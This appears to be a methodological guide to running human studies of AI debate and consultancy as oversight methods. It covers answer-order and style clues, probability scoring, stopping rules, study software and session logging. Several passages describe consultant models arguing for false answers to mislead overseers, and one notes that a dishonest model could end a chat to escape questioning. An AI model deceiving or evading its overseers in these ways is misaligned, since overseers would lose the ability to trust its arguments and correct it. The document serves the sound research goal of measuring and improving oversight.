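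Answer position matters most when people have little other information. Khan and colleagues found minimal position bias among human overseers who had a transcript, but notably more among people who saw only the question and the two answers. Those people were mostly guessing, and a habit such as choosing the first option can easily influence a guess.

Suppose people who are guessing choose the first answer 60% of the time, and the first answer is correct on 70% of the questions. They will score 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. If the correct answer comes first on half the questions, they will score 50%. An unbalanced order can raise the baseline and make a debate look less helpful than it is.

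To keep answer order from biasing the results, a study should randomize which answer comes first and move each answer's speeches with it. Khan and colleagues had model judges read each debate twice, once in each order. People would remember the first reading, so a human study should show the two orders to different people.

### Differences in style and formatting

A model may write differently when it defends a false answer. In some experiments, Khan and colleagues had debaters revise their arguments after reading another model's criticism. Debaters on the wrong side were more likely to mention the critique in the finished argument, so an overseer who noticed this could have voted against any debater who mentioned it. The researchers told the models not to mention the critique and rejected arguments that did.

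They also recommend giving both sides the same prompt. A special prompt for the wrong side can cause subtle differences in behavior, and a model is more likely to concede if its prompt reveals that it is defending a false answer. If the wrong side always concedes, overseers will always be right and the researchers will learn nothing about oversight. Small changes in wording can also affect how often a model concedes. After one minor edit to the consultant's prompt, the consultant conceded on an additional 3% of the questions.

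Using two copies of the same model removes many differences in formatting, such as one side using more bullet points. If two different models debate, each should defend the correct answer in half of the debates. The software can also strip headings, bold text and lists from both sides' arguments.

Screen design can't hide that a model is bad at lying. In Michael and colleagues' study, which used GPT-4 as the consultant, overseers were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. The researchers suggest that a clumsy lie is strong evidence that the consultant is wrong, while overseers never fully stop suspecting an honest consultant. Spotting clumsy lies is a legitimate part of judging, but this advantage would disappear with a more skillful liar, so studies should report the two accuracies separately.

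Style can also lead overseers to the wrong answer. Overseers put too much weight on superficial features of the honest debater's behavior in 13% of the human debates they judged wrongly, and were swayed by rhetoric in 8%. Participants also warned each other not to believe a speaker just for engaging with the overseer's questions.

When the speakers are people, the overseer may recognize a colleague's writing and trust or distrust it for that reason. Michael and colleagues hid everyone's identity until the session ended. Their feedback form asked participants to guess who else had taken part, an easy way to check whether the anonymity had worked.

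### Testing for clues with the arguments removed

A pilot can test for all accidental clues at once, including those the designer didn't anticipate. *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that judge the output of computer vision methods, includes a control that replaces the pictures with white tiles. A judge that still picks the winner must be using something other than the pictures. Another control shows the options in every rotated order, which takes 1,029 composite images for 309 questions.

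Researchers running a debate study could check for clues in the layout by replacing the words of each speech with gray blocks, keeping the lengths, formatting, positions and delays the same, and asking new participants to choose an answer. They should compare these participants' accuracy with that of people who see only the question and the two answers, because the answers themselves can contain hints. In Khan and colleagues' study, people who saw only the question and answers scored 60%, above the 50% expected from guessing. If the group with gray blocks does clearly better, the layout contains clues to the correct answer. With 200 judgments per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the test will detect only large leaks. It also can't detect telltale words, which need a separate search.

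### How layout affects the overseer's understanding of the role

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. The participants worked in four groups, two from computer science and two from psychology. Each person received printed answers with the AI's points and a sample solution, and had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each.

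In all four groups, people began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which they later described as inefficient. One participant knew that the task was to oversee the AI, but the pages looked like an exam, and the participant explained that "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits".

The format was probably not the only cause. The instructions asked participants to check whether the AI had assigned valid points, which they could reasonably take as a request to check every answer. Someone in the same group also blamed the lack of information about the AI. The same habit would be a serious problem in an oversight study, because researchers would be measuring unaided skill if overseers ignored the model's argument and solved each question alone.

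The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the task. One separated finding errors from correcting them, and all four added ways to sort or group the tests. Nobody tested whether these ideas work. An experimenter can't remove the individual buttons, because the study needs a judgment on every item, but the wording of the response field can direct attention to the model. For example, the experimenter can ask "Is the AI's grade justified?" instead of providing an empty box for points, which encourages the overseer to do the grading.

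A longer study by Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, found a problem that layout could not solve. The researchers followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. In week 9, the researchers added features including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing them with other tutors and an inbox with feedback on the tutors' comments.

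The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page most, but they were still unsure what they were supposed to judge. One said that "tutors really don't know what exactly is the goal for the AI", and another had noticed that they judged the same problem in opposite ways in two conversations. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and show where reviewers disagree, but somebody has to set the standard. Michael and colleagues set one by telling overseers to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. They did not require overseers to vote against a debater caught in a lie. A study's screen should state its standard as plainly as those instructions did.

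The tutors had also been sharing anonymized conversations privately before the sharing page existed. In an experiment, such sharing could let one overseer's opinion influence another's. Michael and colleagues held feedback sessions about a story only after everyone had finished debating or judging it.

Small qualitative studies like these can show that a problem occurs and suggest why, but not how common it is or whether a new layout would fix it. One remark about formatting is a good reason to watch for the same reaction in a pilot, but it doesn't show that formatting usually has this effect. In the tutor study, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery of the task after the new features arrived. But the researchers changed the assistant's behavior that same week in response to the tutors' earlier comments. Either change could explain the higher ratings, and so could practice.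 All eight tutors switched to the new interface, and they used it for only about three weeks. Neither study compared how many of the AI's mistakes people caught with different layouts.

### Checks before launch

1. Judge several sessions without knowing the answers. Khan and colleagues found repeated quotations, concessions and misused quote tags this way.
2. Open the study on a small laptop and check that the question, both answers and the response controls stay visible.
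3. Count how often the correct answer comes first in each condition.
4. Compare the speeches for right and wrong answers by word count, formatting and number of truncation notes.
5. Search for words that appear mainly on one side, including apologies and references to instructions.
6. Delay one speech on purpose and confirm that the overseer can't tell which side was late.
7. Run the version with gray blocks.
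8. Ask pilot participants to explain in their own words what they are judging and by what standard.

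## Collecting the judgment and ending the session

After arranging the screen, the designer has to decide how overseers enter their judgments, whether they enter one before seeing any help, and who decides when the session ends.

### Binary choices, probabilities and confidence ratings

A binary choice is the simplest response. The overseer picks one of two answers, and the researchers count the correct picks. But an overseer who barely leans towards an answer records the same choice as one who has seen decisive evidence for it.

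A probability separates these two cases. Michael and colleagues had overseers divide 100% between the two answers. Khan and colleagues used a scale from 5% to 95%, so nobody could claim to be certain. Researchers can still convert a probability into a choice by taking the answer rated above 50%, but they need a rule for answers of exactly 50%, which they can either forbid or count as half correct.

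A third format combines a choice with a separate confidence rating from 0 to 100. This may feel more natural to people who don't think in probabilities, but the ratings are harder to interpret. Carro and colleagues labeled the ends of their scale "not at all confident" and "extremely confident". A guess between two options has a 50% chance of being right, so some participants who are guessing may enter 0 and others 50.

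Measured overconfidence depends heavily on how a confidence rating is interpreted. Before reading a debate, Carro and colleagues' participants gave an average rating of 58, and 41% of them were right. If the rating is a probability, they were overconfident by 17 percentage points. If 0 means a coin flip and 100 means certainty, a rating of 58 corresponds to a probability of 79%, and they were overconfident by 38 points. A study that measures calibration should therefore ask for a probability and explain that 50% means a pure guess. A rating is good enough for sorting judgments by confidence.

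It also helps to ask for a sentence or two of explanation with the final judgment, since this can reveal that someone misread the question or clicked the wrong answer.

### Recording a judgment before the session

If 70% of overseers are right after a debate, the debate may have helped them, or they may have known the answer already. Khan and colleagues checked for prior knowledge by running a separate experiment in which overseers saw only the questions and answers. Asking for a judgment before and after each session removes the need for a separate experiment and shows who changed their minds and in which direction.

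Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used this method on a subject people already had strong opinions about. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical views. Participants judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. For each claim, they chose "true" or "false" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions. Finally, they judged the claim again, rated their confidence again and wrote a justification.

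The table shows the percentage of correct judgments in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Participants | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Skeptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points overall (p < 0.01), by 15 points among people with mainstream views, and by a nonsignificant 5 points among skeptics. These figures compare only final judgments, and the debate groups were already slightly ahead in their first judgments. Measured by improvement from first to final judgment, debate's advantage shrinks to about 8 points overall, 14 points for the mainstream group and 2 points for skeptics, so there is little sign that debate worked better than consultancy for skeptics.

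The first judgments also show how people responded to a consultant who disagreed with them. When participants were initially wrong and the consultant was right, they ended up right in 75% of 83 sessions. When participants were initially right and the consultant was wrong, they kept the right answer in only 49% of 140 sessions. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, these results are a RAIR of 0.75 and an RSR of 0.49.

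Debate's main benefit was that people gave up fewer correct answers, which final accuracy alone would not have shown. Among participants who were right at first but had little confidence, 12% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Among those who were right and highly confident, the figures were 13% and 27%. Debate and consultancy did not differ significantly in how often they corrected people who started out wrong.

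### Changes of mind in Carro and colleagues' experiment

Rahman and colleagues' participants each judged several claims, so what they learned in one session could have affected the next. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, each person judged only one debate or consultancy. A session went like this:

1. The participant chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.
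2. The participant chose between two specific statements on the same topic and rated their confidence. One said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest.
3. The participant read a three-round debate about the specific statements, or questioned a consultant for three rounds.
4. The participant answered an attention check about an undisputed detail.
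5. The participant chose between the specific statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

Carro and colleagues used the first step to balance the sample. It could not replace the second step, because general and specific beliefs agreed only 67% of the time.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
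| Switched from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Change in accuracy, with 95% margin of error | +16 ± 10 points | −2.5 ± 14 points |
| p-value, corrected for multiple tests | .028 | 1.0 |
| Average confidence rating, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but about as many people switched away from the right answer as switched to it, so measured accuracy did not improve. Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did. The margins of error, calculated from the numbers of people who switched, are wide enough that consultancy could have improved accuracy by more than 10 points.

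The debate group's low starting point may also have exaggerated its gain. If fewer than half of a group guess correctly, the group is likely to improve somewhat just by guessing again. Two other groups in the experiment also gave judgments before and after reading a debate, then discussed it with other people or with language models. Before that discussion, accuracy had risen from 52% to 63% in the first group and from 50% to 54% in the second, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of 10 points with a margin of error of about 5. This is still good evidence that reading debates helped, but the effect is probably smaller than the 16 points in the main result.

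A control group could show how much of the gain comes from answering twice. Its members would answer, read something unrelated of the same length, and answer again.

Carro and colleagues also asked a different question at the end. After a debate on the 1970s policy, participants might judge a claim about a supersonic plane that crashed in 2000. This tests whether people learned something about the topic or only picked a winner. Of 89 people, 58% answered the new question correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Because the first and last questions differ, this version cannot show whether a particular person changed their mind.

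### Requiring a decision before advice

Asking people for a first judgment measures what they knew, but it can also affect their final judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which about 200 people chose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice in one version of the interface, wait for it in another, and request it in a third. Taken together, these three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it.

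The extra effort had drawbacks. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may be least helpful to the overseers who need them most. The main comparison grouped the three designs together, so it provides little evidence of how much deciding first contributes by itself.

People who commit to an answer first may also defend it against good advice, which would replace over-reliance with under-reliance. This is a minor concern when the source is a hidden story, because overseers begin close to 50% and have no opinion to defend. It matters more in fact-checking, where people arrive with opinions. If overseers would see the model's answer immediately in practice, the designer can ask only some participants for a first judgment and compare their final accuracy with everyone else's.

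The designer must also decide whether the model sees these judgments. Michael and colleagues showed the overseer's current probabilities to the debaters, so the debaters could see whom they still had to convince. Carro and colleagues kept participants' prior beliefs from the debaters. Hiding this information is safer if the study is meant to measure the strength of the arguments, since a model that knows what someone believes can tailor its case to that person.

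### A score that makes honesty the best strategy

Overseers need a reason to report probabilities carefully. Giving them points equal to the probability they assigned to the right answer would encourage exaggeration. An overseer who was 70% sure would expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points for saying so, but 0.7 points for claiming to be 100% sure.

Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic score instead:

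Score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the final probability on the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the overseer chose another round. The best score is 0, for giving the right answer 100% without asking for another round. Giving each answer 50% at the first opportunity scores −1. The expected scores for someone who is actually 70% sure show how steep the penalty is for confident mistakes.

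| Probability reported | Expected score, before the charge for rounds |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.88 |
| 90% | −1.10 |
| 99% | −2.00 |

This scoring rule is "strictly proper", meaning that overseers get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. In the Pashkov debate, the overseer continued twice, finished at 99% for the right answer, and scored −0.11. In the human consultancy, the overseer continued ten times, finished at 40% for the right answer, and scored −1.82.

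Because few people can work out logarithms in their heads, the overseer's screen included a bar graph of the two possible scores. At 90% confidence, ignoring the penalty for rounds, the score is −0.15 if the overseer is right and −3.32 if they are wrong. At 99%, the scores are −0.01 and −6.64. The overseer can see that going from 90% to 99% gains only 0.14 points if they are right and loses 3.32 if they are wrong.

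Michael and colleagues paid participants by the hour, regardless of score, and ranked them by average score on a leaderboard. The graph and the ranking did not prevent overconfidence. In human debates, only 88% of judgments made with at least 95% confidence were right. Nobody compared screens with and without the graph, so overconfidence might have been worse without it.

### The price of another round

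The charge of 0.05 is meant to stop overseers from prolonging a debate until they have seen most of the story. Michael and colleagues chose the amount by considering an overseer who is 90% sure. The expected score before any charges is:

0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ −0.469

If another round raises the overseer's confidence to 92%, it becomes:

0.92 × log₂(0.92) + 0.08 × log₂(0.08) ≈ −0.402

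The improvement of 0.067 is more than the cost of the round, so continuing pays off.

This calculation assumes that confidence will rise, but an overseer who is sure of a rise should already be at 92%. Before reading the next round, a consistent overseer must expect the possible rises and falls to average out. Another round is worth reading for the chance that it will substantially change the overseer's mind. If the round is equally likely to move them to 92% or 88%, the expected score improves by only 0.003, and they should stop. If there is an 80% chance of moving to 95% and a 20% chance of dropping to 70%, the expected improvement is 0.064, and they should continue.

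Each round lowers the overseer's score by 0.05 bits. An average round of human debate supplied 0.09 bits of information, more than enough to offset this, while a round in the other three settings supplied 0.01 bits or less. The average score was accordingly highest for human debate, at −0.89, compared with −1.24 for human consultancy, −1.20 for GPT-4 debate and −1.16 for GPT-4 consultancy. In every setting except human debate, the average overseer would have scored better by entering 50% at the start and leaving.

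### Stopping too early

Even with a small penalty for continuing, overseers often stopped too soon. Of the human debates that ended in a wrong judgment, 25% had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, the overseer ended the debate immediately after switching to the other answer, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. The figures for human consultancy were 8% and 4%.

One of these debates was about Robert, a character who has killed a man named Peter. The overseer had to decide whether Robert was emotionally torn or ruled entirely by cold logic. The debater with the right answer quoted a line about a tear running down Robert's cheek, and the other quoted Robert calling himself a being of logic. The overseer found the first debater's case weak, guessed that "there is likely to be no follow up", and ended the debate with 70% on the wrong answer. Another round would have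 carried a 0.05-point penalty and given the first debater a chance to explain the tear.

Michael and colleagues suggest that they had not accounted for the time and effort of judging another round. They propose making overseers wait at least one more round after the first round, or after changing their minds. Alternatively, a study could offer a larger reward for being right.

The extra round might help less than these percentages suggest. About 24 human debates ended in a wrong judgment, so the two problems account for roughly eight of the 154 debates. Correcting all eight would raise accuracy by about five percentage points. Michael and colleagues do not report how many correct judgments followed a single round. If stopping after one round was just as common among correct judgments, it may not have caused the errors.

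Khan and colleagues avoided early stopping by fixing the length of debates at three rounds. A fixed length is easier to run and gives every overseer a similar amount to read. It is also the only option when people judge finished transcripts. But it makes overseers continue after the question is settled, and it cuts off debates that need longer. An overseer can still change their mind at the last minute because of a third-round claim that nobody has a chance to answer. A fixed length also removes the threat of a further round, which Michael and colleagues think helps keep debaters honest.

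No study has directly compared the two rules with human overseers. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds on 400 questions, but only with language models as judges. Longer debates, of up to six rounds, did not make judges more accurate than short ones did, and weaker judges became less accurate after two rounds. In consultancy, accuracy improved with more rounds, perhaps because the repeated questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. These results are a reason not to assume longer debates are better, but human judges may respond differently.

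For live debates, a reasonable compromise is to require two rounds, forbid stopping in a round where the overseer's preferred answer changed, and set a maximum of perhaps six. The software should not penalize overseers for rounds that the rules require. These rules would have made no difference in the Pashkov debate, because the overseer changed sides in the second round and chose to hear a third.

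The software can also measure whether compulsory rounds help. When an overseer asks to stop, the software saves their probabilities, runs the compulsory round and then asks for their probabilities again. Comparing the two sets shows how many errors the round corrected and how many it introduced.

### Setting aside unconfident judgments

Researchers can also use judges' confidence to keep only the judgments most likely to be right. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, dropping judgments below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from about 88% to 94%. These figures imply that roughly 77% of the dropped judgments were right.

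The benefit depends on how well confidence tracks accuracy, which varies between studies.

| Debates judged by people | Confidence required | Accuracy of all judgments | Accuracy of those kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, static debate | 75% | 88% | 94% | 65% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | 95% | 84% | 88% | not reported |
| Carro and colleagues | 75 out of 100 | 61% | 74% | not reported |
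| Carro and colleagues | 85 out of 100 | 61% | 75% | 28% |

Khan and colleagues' overseers tended to be underconfident in debates, so those who reported high confidence were usually right. Michael and colleagues' overseers were overconfident when they reported the highest confidence, and a much stricter confidence threshold improved accuracy by only four points. In Carro and colleagues' data, raising the threshold from 75 to 85 improved accuracy by just one point.

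A confidence threshold is less trustworthy when a single model tries to persuade the participant. In Carro and colleagues' study, participants in consultancy were more confident than those who had read a debate, but they were right less often. A fixed threshold would probably keep more of the consultancy judgments, including many wrong ones. Khan and colleagues found that debate was more accurate than consultancy at every threshold they tried.

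Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. By the usual formula, someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, so the ratings people gave after consultancy, taken as probabilities, were worse than always saying 50%. The ambiguous rating scale may explain some of this.

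Questions that fall below the threshold still need an answer, and one option is to give them to more overseers and combine the results. Khan and colleagues had four to eight judgments per question under each protocol. When they added up the confidence given to each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Much of that gain may come from using several people rather than from weighting their votes by confidence. In Carro and colleagues' data, a simple majority of three people was right in 62.5% of 72 groups, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%, a difference of two groups.

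The designer should choose the threshold for keeping a judgment from pilot data and use the same threshold in the main study. Picking whichever threshold looks best after the main study will overstate the method's accuracy. The write-up should report the share of judgments kept alongside the accuracy, because almost any method looks good if it is scored only on the easiest questions.

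## Choosing study software and recording sessions

After setting the rules for turns, evidence, display and judgments, the designer needs software that applies them in the same way in every session. It has five main jobs:

1. Assign conditions. The software should choose at random which interface, question and answer order each person gets. It should also keep track of what people have already seen, since someone who has judged one question about a story knows too much to judge another.
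2. Call a live model. The software sends the prompt, waits for the reply and copes with slow or failed requests. A study that uses finished transcripts can skip this job.
3. Enforce turns. In a debate, this includes holding back the first speech until the second is ready.
4. Verify evidence. Quotations have to match the source, and the matching should run on the server. Overseers can inspect anything a web page sends to their browser, including a story that the page doesn't display.
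5. Record events, so that researchers can later reconstruct what the overseer saw and did.

Survey tools handle the first job well. None of the general platforms below lists a quote verifier as a feature, so a study with a hidden text will need some programming with any of them.

### Code from the two debate studies

The code that two research groups released with their debate studies comes closest to meeting these requirements. Michael's *Debate*, the guide to the New York University platform, describes three programs that run side by side. One is the website where people write and judge, another passes transcripts to GPT-4, and the third draws charts of the results. An administrator adds participants and creates debates on a page of the site. The platform already enforces the full turn order, including simultaneous opening statements. But its code is in Scala, a less common programming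 language, and a lab would have to replace the GPT-4 connection to use a current model.

*LLM Debate*, from the UCL DARK research group at University College London, contains the code for Khan and colleagues' study. Most of it is Python scripts that generate debates and consultancies and have a model judge them. One command runs all the protocols on ten QuALITY questions, and settings change the model, the number of rounds or the number of spare arguments. The release also includes a website for human trials, an example trial setup, and the debates from the original trial. It is a good starting point for producing finished transcripts, although its examples use GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, which are long out of date.

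Both releases come from finished studies, so a lab that adopts either should expect to maintain it. Michael and colleagues report that they needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results, because of the complexity of the design, engineering and logistics. That year includes recruiting participants and running 413 sessions, so it doesn't show how long the software took to build. A lab that reuses the code could save some of the work. Limited engineering capacity was one reason they added consultancy and the GPT-4 debaters late, so a designer should have every condition working before collecting any data.

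### General platforms

Deliberate Lab is a platform for live experiments with people and language models, built mainly at Google DeepMind. Researchers can build an experiment without writing code by combining ready-made stages, such as a survey, a group chat or a vote. In *Deliberate Lab*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) report on the first 12 months of the platform's public version, which opened in October 2024. In that time, 88 registered experimenters created 597 experiments, and the platform recorded 9,195 participant entries.

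Many of these 597 experiments were not full studies. Of the 222 from the last six months, for which detailed records exist, 74% never had a participant, presumably because researchers were only trying things out. About 39% included a language model. Over the full year, experimenters removed participants 393 times and sent 527 attention checks, of which participants passed 75%. The figures show that the platform can handle large live studies and that these need supervision while they run, but not how well the platform suits an oversight study.

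In one of the largest experiments, 1,000 people in groups of four discussed a survival task and elected a leader. The psychology student who ran it wrote no code and estimated that programming it in other software would have taken two to three months. An economics student who studied three-way bargaining had to program a new stage, and a debate with held-back speeches would probably need one too. Qian and colleagues interviewed active users, who are more likely than most people to be satisfied. Several still asked for two missing features that an oversight study could use: launching many versions of an experiment at once, and sending people down different paths depending on their answers.

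Some of Deliberate Lab's convenient features could also damage an oversight study. Experimenters can change a model's prompt during a session and enter responses on a participant's behalf. Participants can return to earlier stages, so researchers should check in a pilot that nobody can revise a first judgment after reading the debate.

Simple Chat does less but is easier to add to an existing survey. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2026) describes a chat window that researchers can embed in survey tools such as Qualtrics, oTree and LimeSurvey. The participant can't send another message until the model replies, and the researcher can limit the number of turns or have the model write first. The software can also return a reply as plain text instead of displaying it, so a designer could run a quote verifier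 before showing anything to the overseer.

The web address of the chat window contains a label for the experimental condition, and anyone can read this label in the page's code. A label such as "consultant_wrong" would give away the answer, so the labels should be random codes.

*Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) presents a platform that reads a whole experiment from one text file. The file lists the pages, the random assignment, the timers, and each model's prompt and permissions, so a reviewer can check the protocol without reading program code. Models can act as well as talk, for example by editing a shared document or ending a chat. An oversight study should normally not let models end a chat, because a dishonest consultant could do so to escape an awkward question. An earlier version of Pairit supported a study of 2,234 people who produced advertisements in pairs.

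Pairit may not be open source. Ju and Aral describe its source code as "public for inspection" but name no license, and permission to read code doesn't include permission to copy or change it. Studies run on the platform of Pairium, a company Ju and Aral co-founded. A lab planning a long study on it should first agree on terms with the company and prepare for possible changes to the service.

HARP (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) is an interface that records in unusual detail how people write to a model. It logs how long they take to compose a message, what they delete and where they pause. When the team presented it in July 2026, they had not yet collected any study data and announced no release of the code. For now, HARP is more useful as a source of ideas about logging than as software for a new study.

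A team with a programmer can build on older frameworks. Economists and psychologists use oTree for interactive games, Empirica supports live experiments with groups, and jsPsych runs tasks for single participants in a browser. Ju and Aral found no built-in support for AI models in any of them. Version 6.0 of oTree can call outside services, but Bermudez Schettino and colleagues note that researchers still have to build the chat window and save the conversation themselves, and that simultaneous requests might interfere with each other.

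| Software | License | Live model | Turn control | Logging | Hosting | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU debate platform | See license file | GPT-4 | Full debate and consultancy order | Speeches, and probabilities on every turn | Own server | Study code from 2023, no packaged releases |
| Khan and colleagues' code | See license file | OpenAI and Anthropic models | Set number of rounds | Transcripts and judgments | Own server | Study code from 2024 |
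| Deliberate Lab | Open source | Gemini, OpenAI and compatible models | Stages, timers and waiting screens, with free chat inside a stage | Chats, surveys and model calls | Public site or own copy | Team and outside contributors active in late 2025 |
| Simple Chat | CC BY 4.0 | Any model with an OpenAI-compatible connection | One message at a time, optional turn limit | Messages with times, prompts and usage | Max Planck Institute or own server | Documentation current in November 2026 |
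| HARP | None announced | Configurable live models | Not documented | Messages, writing time, deletions and pauses | Not documented | New in July 2026 |
| Pairit | None stated, source open to inspection | OpenAI and Anthropic models | Model replies on entry, to every message or at set intervals | Interface events, prompts, model settings and document edits | Company's platform | Test release to outside labs in 2026 |
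| oTree | Open source | Add-on or own code | Own code | Structured export | Own server | Version 6.0 listed in 2025 |
| Empirica | Open source | Own code | Own code, for live groups | Structured export | Own server | Check latest release |
| jsPsych | Open source | Own code | Own code, for one person | Structured export | Own website | Check latest release |

"Open source" covers licenses with different conditions, so a lab that plans to change or redistribute the code should read the license itself. CC BY 4.0, which requires users to credit the authors, is an unusual choice for software because Creative Commons wrote it for texts, images and similar works.

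An ordinary survey tool or jsPsych is enough for studies that use finished transcripts. An AI safety researcher interviewed by Qian and colleagues saw no need for a live platform while the work involved no direct interaction. For conversations with one assistant, Simple Chat inside a survey is the quickest option, as long as the overseer doesn't need verified quotations. For live debates, it makes sense to update one of the two debate platforms if the lab wants the same turn rules as the original study, or to program a new stage for Deliberate Lab if it needs hundreds of participants and tools for managing them.

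### What to record

An event log is a time-stamped record of each thing the overseer, the model and the interface did. Storage costs almost nothing, but nobody can recover an event that the software didn't save. The log should contain at least the following:

| Subject | What to save |
|---|---|
| Session | Participant code, condition, question, answer order and software version |
| Displayed text | Exact words and formatting, with the times when they began and finished appearing |
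| Model calls | Provider, model version, settings, full prompt and full reply |
| Evidence | Each quotation and the result of its check, and each source the overseer opened, closed or searched |
| Writing | When the overseer began and sent each message, with edits, deletions, long pauses and pasted text |
| Judgments | Every first, interim and final judgment, with its time |
| Failures | Errors, timeouts, retries and lost connections, and what the overseer saw meanwhile |
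| Interventions | Anything an experimenter changed or entered during the session |

The session log needs separate entries for the model's reply and the text shown to the overseer, because the two often differ. The software may cut a long reply, mark a quotation as unverified or remove reasoning that the overseer shouldn't see. If researchers save only the reply, they can't tell later what the overseer saw.

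For each model call, Pairit saves the provider, model name, prompt, conversation, raw output and temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's replies vary. Pairit's standard events cover clicks, chat messages, timers and document edits, but a designer who adds a custom page for opening sources has to define the events for that page.

Some software records less than the designer might expect. Deliberate Lab keeps answers in the participant's browser until the participant submits them, so its database won't show that someone moved a slider to 90% and then back to 60%. If such changes matter to the study, the designer has to add code that saves them.

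Every entry also needs a session code and a sequence number. Timestamps should come from the server's clock, since clocks on participants' computers can be wrong. Each request to the model needs its own identifier, which stays the same when the software retries the request. Otherwise an analyst may count one question from the overseer as two.

### A worked example

Suppose an overseer has to decide whether Marsh sold the ship in the earlier invented story. The correct answer is no, but a single consultant argues for yes. The overseer can click on a quotation to see the text around it.

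| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Interface | Shows the question and both answers |
| 0:12 | Overseer | Enters 50% for "sold" |
| 0:14 | Server | Sends request 1 to the model |
| 0:16 | Interface | Starts showing reply 1, with quotation 1 |
| 0:31 | Interface | Finishes showing reply 1 |
| 1:10 | Overseer | Enters 80% for "sold" |
| 1:52 | Overseer | Asks whether anyone in the story disputes the sale |
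| 1:52 | Server | Sends request 2 |
| 2:22 | Server | Cancels request 2 after 30 seconds without a reply |
| 2:23 | Server | Sends request 2 again |
| 2:26 | Interface | Starts showing reply 2, with quotation 2 |
| 2:38 | Interface | Finishes showing reply 2 |
| 2:55 | Overseer | Opens the text around quotation 1 |
| 3:15 | Overseer | Closes it |
| 3:30 | Overseer | Enters 25% for "sold" |
| 3:40 | Overseer | Opens the text around quotation 2 |
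| 3:50 | Browser | Reports that the study page is hidden |
| 5:00 | Browser | Reports that the page is visible again |
| 5:10 | Overseer | Closes the text around quotation 2 |
| 5:30 | Overseer | Enters 10% for "sold" and ends the session |

The simplest measure of time to decision is the whole session, 5 minutes 30 seconds, or 330 seconds. But the overseer spent 2 seconds waiting for the first reply to appear and 34 seconds waiting for the second. The study page was also hidden for 70 seconds. None of these periods overlap, so the overseer had the material in view for:

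330 − 2 − 34 − 70 = 224 seconds

If one interface makes more model calls than another, researchers who don't correct for waiting time might conclude that it makes people deliberate longer when it only makes them wait longer.

The log needs the times when a reply starts and finishes appearing, because these can be many seconds apart. Simple Chat reveals text at 20 milliseconds per character, so a 750-character reply takes 15 seconds to appear, even if the model has already written all of it. A designer who wants to measure reading time can remove this animation.

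The log shows that the overseer opened the context of both quotations, one for 20 seconds and the other for 90. The page was hidden for 70 of those 90 seconds, so the overseer had at most 40 seconds to read the two passages.

The overseer's probability for "sold" went from 50% to 80%, then to 25% and finally to 10%. The preferred answer switched once, from yes to no, between 1:10 and 3:30. If the software had saved only the first and last judgments, the session would look like steady progress toward the correct answer, from 50% to 90%. The interim judgments show that the consultant's first reply misled the overseer.

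Researchers can also measure each step in bits, using the probability of the correct answer:

| Period | Probability of the correct answer | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | 50% to 20% | −1.32 |
| Second reply and context of quotation 1 | 20% to 75% | +1.91 |
| Context of quotation 2 | 75% to 90% | +0.26 |
| Whole session | 50% to 90% | +0.85 |

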